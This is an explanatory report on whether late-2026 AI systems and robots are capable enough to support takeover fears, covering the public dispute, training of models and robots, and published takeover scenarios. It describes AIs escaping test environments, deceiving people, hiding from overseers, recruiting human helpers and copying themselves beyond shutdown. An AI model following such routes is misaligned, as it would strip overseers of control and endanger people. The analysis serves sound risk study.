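# Are today's robots and AI systems capable enough to support fears of takeover?

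## What "takeover" means and what the dispute is about

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event where AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and people cannot take it back. Writers on AI have warned of something like it for years, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some of the researchers who build AI systems now say that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. Others reply that robots can barely fold laundry, that chatbots only repeat what they have read, and that the fear is science fiction. Much of this disagreement is about facts that people can check, namely what robots and AI systems can do as of late 2026 and how far that falls short of what a takeover would require. The rest is about values and guesses about the future.

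### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after a total of three years there and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field and helps design its own successors. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

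Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. He said researchers can see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. None of this is about what AI can do. He addressed that in another post, quoted by Fortune, which said AIs "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that can acquire real power and resources. Most of the dispute is about whether this will happen soon.

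Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, then publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, warning that AI could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

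Hubinger's post gave a figure of 10% without explaining how it was reached. The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects that the figure seems "plucked out of thin air". That seems a fair complaint about evidence but a less fair one about probability, since people can hold a sensible degree of belief about an event that has never happened, and 10% is a way of stating one. Still, nobody else can check the figure without seeing the reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, called the estimate "not unreasonable" on British television, as Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton's agreement shows that the belief is not confined to one company, but it does not explain how the estimate was reached.

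The replies came quickly and raised different objections. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon and thinks extinction would be hard to bring about even if they did. Ball thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from fraud, deepfakes and other harms AI already causes. President Trump called the whole idea a hoax, including the notion that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", in a post that RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reproduces. The technology journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. Franzen worries more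 about people who use AI to hurt other people.

Much of the American public seems to share the worry. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research survey, dated 9 September and based on roughly 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party, and a technology think tank has criticised its earlier AI polling for leading questions, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

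### Degrees of losing control

Takeover is the extreme case of loss of control, which means that an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control. Loss of control can be brief and trivial or permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions from research papers, laws and government reports and found no consensus. A group of experts who met in Singapore reserved the term for AI that operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in a bill before the US Senate includes any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English. Some writers require an AI more intelligent than humans, or a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable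 machine".

Stix and colleagues therefore propose grades. They place each scenario on two scales: severity, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then distinguish three cases:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the level of economic damage at which US agencies speak of a national-level event.
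- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. Their example is human extinction.

The paper acknowledges that these boundaries are rough. It drew them by plotting twelve scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. A single proxy probably can't do much to distinguish large damage from damage that is hard to stop. The grades are still useful because they give small incidents and world-ending ones different names. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Based on press reports, these incidents were deviations. Many of the reports said that the AI had "gone rogue",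 a phrase that could equally describe strict loss of control.

Takeover, as defined at the start, overlaps with the strict grade but is not identical to it. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, but a world in which people survive but can no longer decide anything important, and cannot change that, would be a takeover. AI could also contribute to extinction without taking over, for instance if a person used it to design a weapon. Hubinger's figure is for AI killing everyone, so it is not quite an estimate of the chance of takeover, which could be much higher or lower.

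### How language models and agents are made

Most of the systems in the dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network, that is, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text. They split an enormous collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. Then they adjust the numbers so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable, and repeat this over trillions of tokens. For a passage of $N$ tokens, the quantity they try to make small is

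$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token $x_t$ after seeing everything before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the penalty for that token is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). At 0.9 it is about 0.11. Nobody tells the network any grammar, chemistry or arithmetic at this stage. Whatever it picks up of these, it picks up because they help with the prediction.

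A network with only this training continues text, so developers next train it to answer questions, using examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a second model that imitates human preferences or, for a verifiable task such as writing a program that comes with tests, an automatic check. Text prediction trains a model to match what somebody wrote, while reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks rewards any answer that works, even if nobody has written it before. The common description of a language model as a machine for predicting the next word is accurate for the first stage of training but leaves out the later ones.

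An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model finishes or somebody stops it. An agent can therefore send an email or copy a file even though the model itself only produces text. It can also run for hours and work alongside copies of itself. Its access depends on which tools and passwords people have connected to the loop and, as the summer's incidents showed, on which ones they left within reach by mistake.

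Researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. For example, a model scores 80% if its programs pass the tests on 400 of 500 programming problems. A score can overstate a model's ability if the problems, or very similar ones, were in its training data, or if the tasks are much tidier than real work. It can also understate that ability if the testers gave the model poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Because results depend on how well testers do this, one failed attempt is weak evidence that a system cannot do something.

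### Capability, propensity and opportunity

An AI system needs capability, propensity and opportunity to do serious harm on its own. Capability is what the system can do when it tries, propensity is what it tends to do, and opportunity is what its surroundings allow. Stix and colleagues divide opportunity further into the setting in which people use the system, its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions. For an agent that handles appointments for a hospital, the hospital is the setting, the agent's email account is an affordance, and a rule that lets it send messages without a human's approval is a permission.

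The OpenAI incident illustrates the difference between capability, propensity and opportunity. A model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment got into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share models and data, which shows that it had the capability. By Ball's account, it did so against its instructions, which is a matter of propensity. OpenAI provided the opportunity. Ball reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that the company had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and inadvertently left a route to the internet. Mitchell concludes that OpenAI lacked proper security. That may well be right, but the model still had the capability to use the route once it was there.

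Anecdotes about AI often conflate the three. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told several audiences that GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, hired a human worker online to solve a visual puzzle and lied about being a robot. Harari concludes that AI can already manipulate people. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter's essay in Quanta Magazine, calls the story "wildly misleading" and examines the transcripts of the experiment. Harari's version leaves out what the researchers told the model to do and what they gave it, and how much the episode proves about capability depends on those details.

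This report is about capability, so it sets aside some of the replies to Coxon. Franzen's belief that a powerful AI would value humanity is a claim about propensity, or what an AI is inclined to do, and it could be true or false however good robots become. A finding that a system is capable of harm also does not imply that it will cause any. Capability is still worth examining separately, because a system that cannot carry out a takeover will not do so, whatever its inclinations. Capability also affects opportunity. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access, in which case the limits people set would depend partly on how persuasive the system is.

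### Three questions under one name

"Is AI capable enough to take over?" can mean at least three things:

1. Could the robots and AI systems of late 2026 take over?
2. Could their successors in the next few years?
3. Does the weakness of today's systems count as evidence against danger later?

The two sides disagree less about present systems than the headlines suggest. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), Coxon told CNN that current AI is no threat to civilisation but that its rate of improvement frightens him. Marcus, from the other side, says that machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually. Neither expects a takeover by the systems of 2026. They disagree about how soon much stronger systems will arrive and what would happen then.

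Even so, people on each side use a fact about the present to settle a question about the future. When CNN asked Coxon for the scenario that could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI incident, as Ball tells it. That incident is evidence about a model of 2026. To get from there to extinction one needs an account of what later systems will be able to do and why nobody would stop them. (Coxon may have said more than this. i24NEWS, reporting on the same interview, has him describing a breach of critical infrastructure.)

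Ball, by contrast, argues that the model was not out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention. He is probably right about that model, and this is a good reason to doubt that the summer's incidents came anywhere near a takeover. But Coxon was warning about systems that do not exist yet, and the dispute is about whether people could switch those off.

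Likewise, the remark about laundry describes present robots, and it bears on later ones only if present weakness is a good guide to later weakness. A limit that has barely moved in twenty years will probably still be there in five, but present weakness is a much poorer guide when the limit has been receding every few months. Both the remark and Trump's picture of robots marching into cities also depend on the assumption that a takeover would need robots.

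## What a takeover would require, with and without robots

Most detailed accounts of how AI might take over begin with software, and robots come in late or not at all. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a vast and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky thinks people should worry about this, and about a similar number of AIs without bodies for the same reason. The comparison holds only if the AIs could do what those humans could.

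### What the published accounts ask for

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written when Carlsmith was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a dangerous system with three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans using a model of the world and carries them out. That model is good enough for the system to predict the effects of gaining power, such as having more computing power, about as well as a person could. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks the third property because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith does not require the system to be superintelligent, or even to match people at everything.

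*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, building AI, situational awareness (knowing, for instance, whether a test is under way) and self-proliferation (escaping and running copies elsewhere). None of the nine is a skill at handling physical objects. The closest is acquiring weapons, where the paper's example is a model that assembles a biological weapon with human assistance. Shevlane and colleagues expect the worst cases to combine several capabilities, but one model need not have them all, since it could get some from its user, from hired online workers or from other AI systems.

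The RAND Corporation, an American institute that studies national security, set stricter conditions because it asked about extinction. According to its 2025 report, an AI would need four things: extinction as its objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND's researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult, and considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more tangible to him than AI doom.

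In the argument made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a takeover requires only superintelligence. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the first premise of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that such a system could dominate the world, but agree less that people would die out. A review in Lawfare treats even whether it would succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question. The premise is hard to test on present systems. It is also close to true by definition, so the argument moves to whether anyone will build a superintelligence. Karnofsky's version is more useful for measurement because it assumes AIs with roughly human abilities.

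### Seizure through computers and human helpers

Karnofsky supposes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. He assumes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations for training and $10^{14}$ per second for running one copy, so the computing power that went into training could afterwards supply

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

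of work. That is about 300 million copies working for a year, or more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The inputs are rough guesses about a system built around 2036. But if each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be 30 million of them. The argument depends much more on whether a copy can really do a skilled person's job without help. It also matters how much the copies add to one another, since they would all share the same blind spots.

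In Karnofsky's scenario, companies run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait, as people planning a revolt mostly avoid isolated attacks they would lose. Some of them find security holes in the company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work. They also use deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment later to recruit people, who rent servers and buy property for them. Karnofsky calls the result an "AI headquarters". Humans own it on paper, so the authorities would have trouble recognising it. The AIs there earn money, buy more computing power, break into other systems and develop weapons, until governments hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. The AIs go on the offensive only after that, together with AIs elsewhere.

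This route doesn't need robots at the start. Human helpers do the physical work, and most of the rest happens on computers. Robots come in later, when the AIs at the headquarters set up factories and make military equipment.

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, and it would probably work if they occupied only a few known data centres. This is why the headquarters matters to the scenario. Carlsmith similarly contrasts an AI that its laboratory catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, which is easy to correct, with one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, which might be very hard to remove. Karnofsky thinks running only a few AIs would not necessarily help, because it would leave a great deal of spare computing power that a single escaped AI could use to multiply without much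 competition.

People would probably get some warning. Carlsmith expects early systems to lie, break out of test environments and take resources in ways that people notice. He thinks this could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. However, a more capable system would be better at predicting which attempts would fail. Fewer incidents could therefore mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that the systems had become better at avoiding detection.

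The scenario's shakiest assumption is that the AIs cooperate. Karnofsky asks readers to grant that, "for some weird reason", AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, including many that people are counting on for help. Without that coordination, the defenders would have capable AI too. Carlsmith expects that by then there will be better ways to detect and resist misbehaving AI, some of them run by AI. He also points out that AI that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best organisations with the best tools.

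### Seizure with robots or weapons

To take over by force, an AI would need machines that can use force, and people would first have to build many of them and connect them to networks. Karnofsky mentions two ways an AI could then gain control of them. People might put it in charge, for instance of military drones, or it might hack in, perhaps through a backdoor that somebody had built into the robots at the factory. He suggests that with enough drones, AIs could defend a piece of territory or strike a deal with a government for protection. Carlsmith adds that automated factories, vehicles and power grids would be easier for an AI to control than ones that depend on human labour, and that there may be many more automated ones by the time such an AI exists.

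This route needs armed or otherwise useful machines from the beginning, but they need not be good at housework. A drone can fly, find a target and release a payload without fingers. Folding laundry takes hands that can handle soft, shapeless things, and repairing a transformer or replacing a failed server part also takes hands. An AI that held a data centre by force would therefore still need people to bring spare parts. A robot's trouble with laundry is weak evidence about whether machines could seize a data centre, but much better evidence about whether they could keep one running.

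People could make biological weapons for an AI without any robots, a possibility that Shevlane and colleagues include in their list. But a pathogen that killed most people would also kill those who keep the AI's computers running. An AI might therefore gain more from threatening to use such a weapon than from using it, and Carlsmith notes that threats of destruction could help a power-seeking system reach its other goals.

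### Gradual handover

In the account of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, nobody seizes anything. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they cannot function without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, that need shrinks, and the handover could go like this:

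1. Companies delegate tasks to AI, and then decisions. Firms that keep people checking everything fall behind the firms that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, and markets respond less to what ordinary people want to buy.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare them with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.
4. Police forces and armies automate. Human soldiers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its own population, and machines weaken that limit.
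5. People who want to reverse all this still have votes, but little money and no labour to withhold.

People as a group could lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. The usual remedies may create new dependence. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they now rely on a government that has less reason to listen to them. Prosperity would not prove that people are safe, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

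This would fit the definition of a takeover, even though people choose every step, if the combined result is a world that most people oppose and cannot change. That could happen because people choose the steps separately, often under pressure from competitors. In a milder version, people stay rich through investments or state payments but have less and less say over the economy. That would count as a takeover if they could no longer reverse it.

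The first steps are mainly office work and need no robots. AI could make most of the decisions in companies and ministries without them, and if people could not undo this, the milder version of a takeover might never need robots. The harsher version does eventually need them, because plumbers, nurses and soldiers could otherwise still withhold their labour, and because the fourth step depends on machines that can police a street.

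*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many agents, with no single defining event. The lack of such an event makes it difficult to test for. Shevlane and colleagues exclude risks of this kind because testing a model reveals less about dangers that depend so heavily on the surrounding society.

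The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse and depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects conflict to begin early, because people respond to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done. The public reaction to Coxon's resignation suggests he has a point.

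Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that those who hold back will lose out to those who do not, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Carlsmith notes that countries have largely avoided human cloning, and that some cut back nuclear power after accidents, yet decades of warnings have not solved climate change. People seem unlikely to lose power without resistance, but resistance in a few countries might only slow the process if their rivals carried on.

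### Who would keep the machines running

An AI runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. People operate the power stations, mine the copper, drive the lorries and staff the chip factories, which cost billions of dollars each, according to Carlsmith. An AI is self-sufficient if it and the machines it controls can do all this indefinitely without human labour. An AI that removed people before becoming self-sufficient would lose its power supply and then its hardware.

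Becoming self-sufficient would be much harder for an AI than winning a battle. It would require hundreds of trades, and much of the work takes place in cramped or dirty places built for human bodies. Carlsmith counts infrastructure suited to humans among the advantages people would have in a conflict. The need for self-sufficiency is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction in the near future, at least if it plans ahead.

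A lack of capable robots would not necessarily prevent a takeover, because an AI could depend on human labour, as rulers always have. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI could get people to work for it. The staff of a power station might not know that an AI was giving the orders, or might not care as long as they were paid.

An AI's dependence on people would still matter, because a takeover is by definition something people cannot reverse. While an AI needs human workers, they could in principle defeat it by refusing to work, though in practice this depends on how well they can organise. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that the possibility of a coup or an uprising restrains them. Yet some of these states have lasted for decades. The lack of capable robots therefore delays the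 last stage of a takeover, in which people become unnecessary. Until then, people could still regain control, though doing so might be very difficult.

This reasoning applies only to an AI whose goals require it to survive. A system that pursued a short-term goal, or misjudged the consequences of its actions, could be just as dangerous without taking over, because it could do irreparable damage even if it stopped working soon afterwards.

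### How the requirements combine

The table lists the three routes. "Long unsupervised work" means carrying out a plan with many steps, and recovering from mistakes, without a person checking each step.

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | Robots at the start? | Robots later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and human helpers | Break into computers, influence people, do original research, work long unsupervised | No | Yes, for replacing the helpers |
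| Robots or weapons | Break into computers or receive command from people, work long unsupervised, act physically | Yes, or automated weapons | Yes, for supply and repair |
| Gradual handover | Work long unsupervised, well enough to replace staff | No | Only for physical jobs and policing |

Every route to takeover requires several things at once, so each route is less likely than any single thing it requires. But the routes are alternatives, so closing one does not close the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that by some future date AI has a 50% chance of being good enough at each of four things: breaking into computers, influencing people, original research and long unsupervised work. Suppose also that it has only a 20% chance of being good enough at physical action, that there is a 20% chance people keep delegating until they cannot go back, and that all six chances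 are independent.

Seizure through computers and helpers needs the first four, so its chance of being open is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. Seizure with robots, in the version where the AI breaks in, comes to $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 5\%$, and gradual handover to $0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\%$. These add up to 21%, but that counts some cases twice because the routes share abilities. The chance that at least one route is open is

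$$0.5\,\bigl[\,1-(1-0.2)\,(1-0.5\,(1-0.75\times 0.8))\,\bigr] = 18\%.$$

The first 0.5 stands for long unsupervised work, which all three routes need. Inside the brackets is the chance that at least one route has everything else it needs. (The 0.75 is the chance that AI lacks either influence over people or original research, and the 0.8 is the chance that it lacks physical action.)

In this example, the total falls only from 18% to 15% if robots never become useful, but it falls to zero if AI never learns to work unsupervised for long periods. A missing ability is most reassuring when every route to takeover depends on it, and here some routes don't depend on physical action.

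The independence assumption is surely wrong, because better models tend to be better at several things at once. If the first four abilities always arrived together, the first route would be open 50% of the time instead of 6%. The numbers also measure only whether a route is open, not whether any AI would take it.

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises, from whether dangerous systems can feasibly be built to whether they would disempower humanity, and arrived at about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

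### Marcus's objections

Marcus doubts that superintelligence and a desire to take over would be enough for machines to kill every last person. Even if they also could not simply be unplugged, he says, somebody would still have to explain how they would do it. He has never seen a sophisticated explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best attempt he knows of, but he finds its explanation weak. He also accuses people who fear AI of imagining a war with machines while knowing "not the slightest thing about how war works".

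Marcus seems largely right about annihilation. RAND's researchers, who study war, also found that causing human extinction would be extremely difficult. But this doesn't tell us much about takeover. Karnofsky defines defeat as a situation in which people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and people would survive the last two. Marcus's objection does apply to what Coxon and Hubinger said, because they spoke of everyone dying.

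In 2021, Carlsmith listed some advantages an AI might have in a war. It might have no "return address", meaning no known location to retaliate against, so the threats that deter nuclear states might not deter it. Biological weapons would not harm it, and it could keep backup copies of itself. These advantages are real, but they come from a footnote and fall well short of a theory of how such a war would go. Long wars depend heavily on supply and repair, and an AI that relied on human workers for both would be in a poor position to fight one.

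Some people answer that asking for a detailed plan is unreasonable, because people can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. But a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, while an AI starts without territory, factories or soldiers. Even the best chess program would lose to a decent amateur if it had only a king and pawns. Nobody knows how large a disadvantage superior intelligence can overcome outside a game. Carlsmith warns against both confidently ruling out strategies that people have not thought of and assuming that an AI could do anything physically possible.

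A better reply to Marcus is that a takeover may not involve a war. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, and in a gradual handover people give AI its power themselves. Knowing how war works would then be less useful than knowing how companies and governments come to depend on a supplier.

### The abilities to measure

Published accounts of takeover together list five abilities that people can look for in today's systems, once overlapping items are merged. The list covers only abilities, so it leaves out motive, which concerns what a system is inclined to do.

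- Physical action, meaning the ability to handle objects, repair equipment and use force through machines. Seizure with robots needs some of it immediately, and self-sufficiency needs nearly all of it.
- Originality, meaning the ability to produce ideas that nobody has written down, such as a new weapon, a better AI system or a plan for a situation without precedent.
- Long unsupervised work, on which all three routes depend.
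- Power over computers, which includes finding security holes, exploiting them without detection and running copies on other people's machines.
- Influence over people, whether by persuasion, deception, payment or threats. An AI without robots would need it to get anything physical done by people who had not already agreed to help.

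## How general-purpose robots work and how well they perform

Physical action is the easiest of the five abilities to watch, but videos are a poor guide to how well robots perform. Companies post clips of robots folding shirts and loading dishwashers. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, warns that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in daily use. Most robots already at work in factories follow a script, so they don't show what general-purpose robots can do either. An arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times would miss it if the frame arrived a hand's width to the left. An AI that had to repair its own power supply would need robots that can handle objects and places nobody planned for.

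### From camera image to movement

A robot foundation model is a neural network, pretrained on broad data, that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model. Developers usually build one on top of a network already trained on pictures and text, so it can recognize objects such as mugs to some extent from the start. Anthropic, which tested language models with robots in July 2026, describes these robot models as pretrained policies. In robotics, a policy is a rule for choosing a robot's next action from its sensor data.

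Suppose someone asks a robot to put a mug on a shelf. The steps are roughly these:

1. The cameras supply images, and sensors in the arm supply the angle of every joint. These go into the network together with the words of the instruction.
2. The network produces a short sequence of targets for the joints and the gripper, covering perhaps the next second.
3. A faster controller adjusts the motors, often hundreds of times a second, so that the arm follows the targets even as the weight of the mug pulls it down.
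4. The cameras take new pictures and the network produces the next sequence.

In symbols, the network computes

$$(I_t,\ q_t,\ \ell)\ \longmapsto\ (a_t,\ a_{t+1},\ \dots,\ a_{t+H-1}),$$

where $I_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $q_t$ for the joint positions, $\ell$ for the instruction and each $a$ for one set of targets. At 50 sets of targets a second, a sequence of $H=50$ lasts one second. A shorter sequence lets the robot react sooner, but the network is large and takes a noticeable time to run. With a longer one the robot moves blind for longer. If the mug slips just after the cameras have taken their pictures, the arm carries on as though it still held it.

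In a humanoid, the fast controller also has to keep the robot upright. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a controller from the chip company NVIDIA and its collaborators. HOVER accepts commands in several forms, such as hand positions, the angles of all the joints or a walking speed from a joystick, and turns them into motor signals at high frequency. A person or a vision-language-action model can supply the commands. Some companies add a slower layer on top. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, has connected an OpenAI model to its robots to track progress on a job.

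### Where the training data come from

Most of these robots learn by imitation. As the roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a person operates the robot by remote control and does the task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. Each recording pairs what the cameras and joints registered with what the operator did next. In the simplest method, developers adjust the network to shrink the squared distance between its targets $\hat a$ and the operator's movements $a$:

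$$L=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\lVert \hat a_{t+k}-a_{t+k}\rVert^{2}.$$

Training a network to copy human operators resembles text prediction, with movements in place of words. Minimizing the network's average error has a well-known flaw. If half the operators reach round the left of a vase and half round the right, the movement with the smallest average error goes straight through the vase. Newer methods therefore train the network to pick one of the movements people made instead of averaging them.

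Teaching a robot a single task can take thousands of demonstrations. According to Rivière and Denain, Google DeepMind used 2,000 to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version of the task, the success rate was 40% with 3,000 demonstrations.

Text, by contrast, already existed when developers needed it. Reading a trillion tokens aloud would take one person about 80 million hours, and developers train language models on many trillions. A thousand operators moving robots eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would record two million hours of data annually. The comparison is crude, since an hour of video holds more raw data than an hour of speech, but robot data clearly accumulate slowly. They also become less useful when the hardware changes, because recordings from one arm only partly apply to another.

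Developers have several ways around the shortage. They can pretrain a model on broad data and then add a small number of demonstrations. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained on one task each, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. Developers can also use ordinary video of people at work, which is plentiful but doesn't record how much force they use.

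Robots can also be trained in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. This suits reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts but can make a robot better than its teachers. On a real robot, every failed attempt takes time, and somebody usually has to put the objects back. HOVER went from simulation to a real robot without any further training. This kind of transfer is more common for moving around than for handling objects, because a simulator can model a rigid foot on a floor fairly accurately but is much less accurate for a fingertip on cloth.

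### Why hands are harder than legs

Rivière and Denain argue that handling objects is harder for robots than moving around, mainly because it tolerates less error. A robot that is 10 cm off course while crossing a room can steer back, but one that misses by that much when reaching for a glass may knock it over and face a new, harder task.

Handling objects is also difficult because cameras capture little about how hard a robot is gripping. A slightly weak grip lets an object slip and a slightly strong one crushes it, but both can look the same from above. The right force also varies by object, and one that suits a cardboard box would ruin a bag of crisps. Flexible objects are even harder to handle. A towel can bunch up in countless ways and changes shape with each pull, whereas a wooden block simply lies on one of its six faces.

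Robot hands have improved little. The roboticist Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the gripper with two parallel fingers, developed in the mid-1960s, is still the dominant robot hand. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has proved strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks, who has built humanoids since 1992, argues in his 2025 essay that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, however much companies spend on training them. He agrees that machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but says that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the learning. Speech systems receive sound split into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image systems receive a grid of pixels and,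 in the classic design, look for the same small patterns everywhere in it, an idea inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text split into tokens. For touch, there is no established way to record, store or play back a sensation.

People depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, some 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were training humanoid robots on video of people's hands, with no data on force or touch.

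Brooks concludes that they are collecting the wrong data. He suspects they are also teaching the wrong thing, because a policy maps what the robot senses now to what it does now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He thinks the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

Some of the best evidence against Brooks's view comes from Holson, his colleague at the robot company Robust.AI. Holson published a "robot Olympics" of fifteen everyday tasks meant to require more than cameras and simple grippers. Within months, Physical Intelligence, another company, had robots turning keys and spreading peanut butter without any force sensing. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" such robots.

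The match films don't fully support Brooks's argument either. The woman still lit the match using her eyes and whatever she could feel in the rest of her hand, though it took her longer. Engineered inputs certainly helped in the three earlier cases, but many later image models have dropped the built-in pattern search Brooks describes and learn very well from enough data. A good way of recording touch might therefore speed up progress without being essential.

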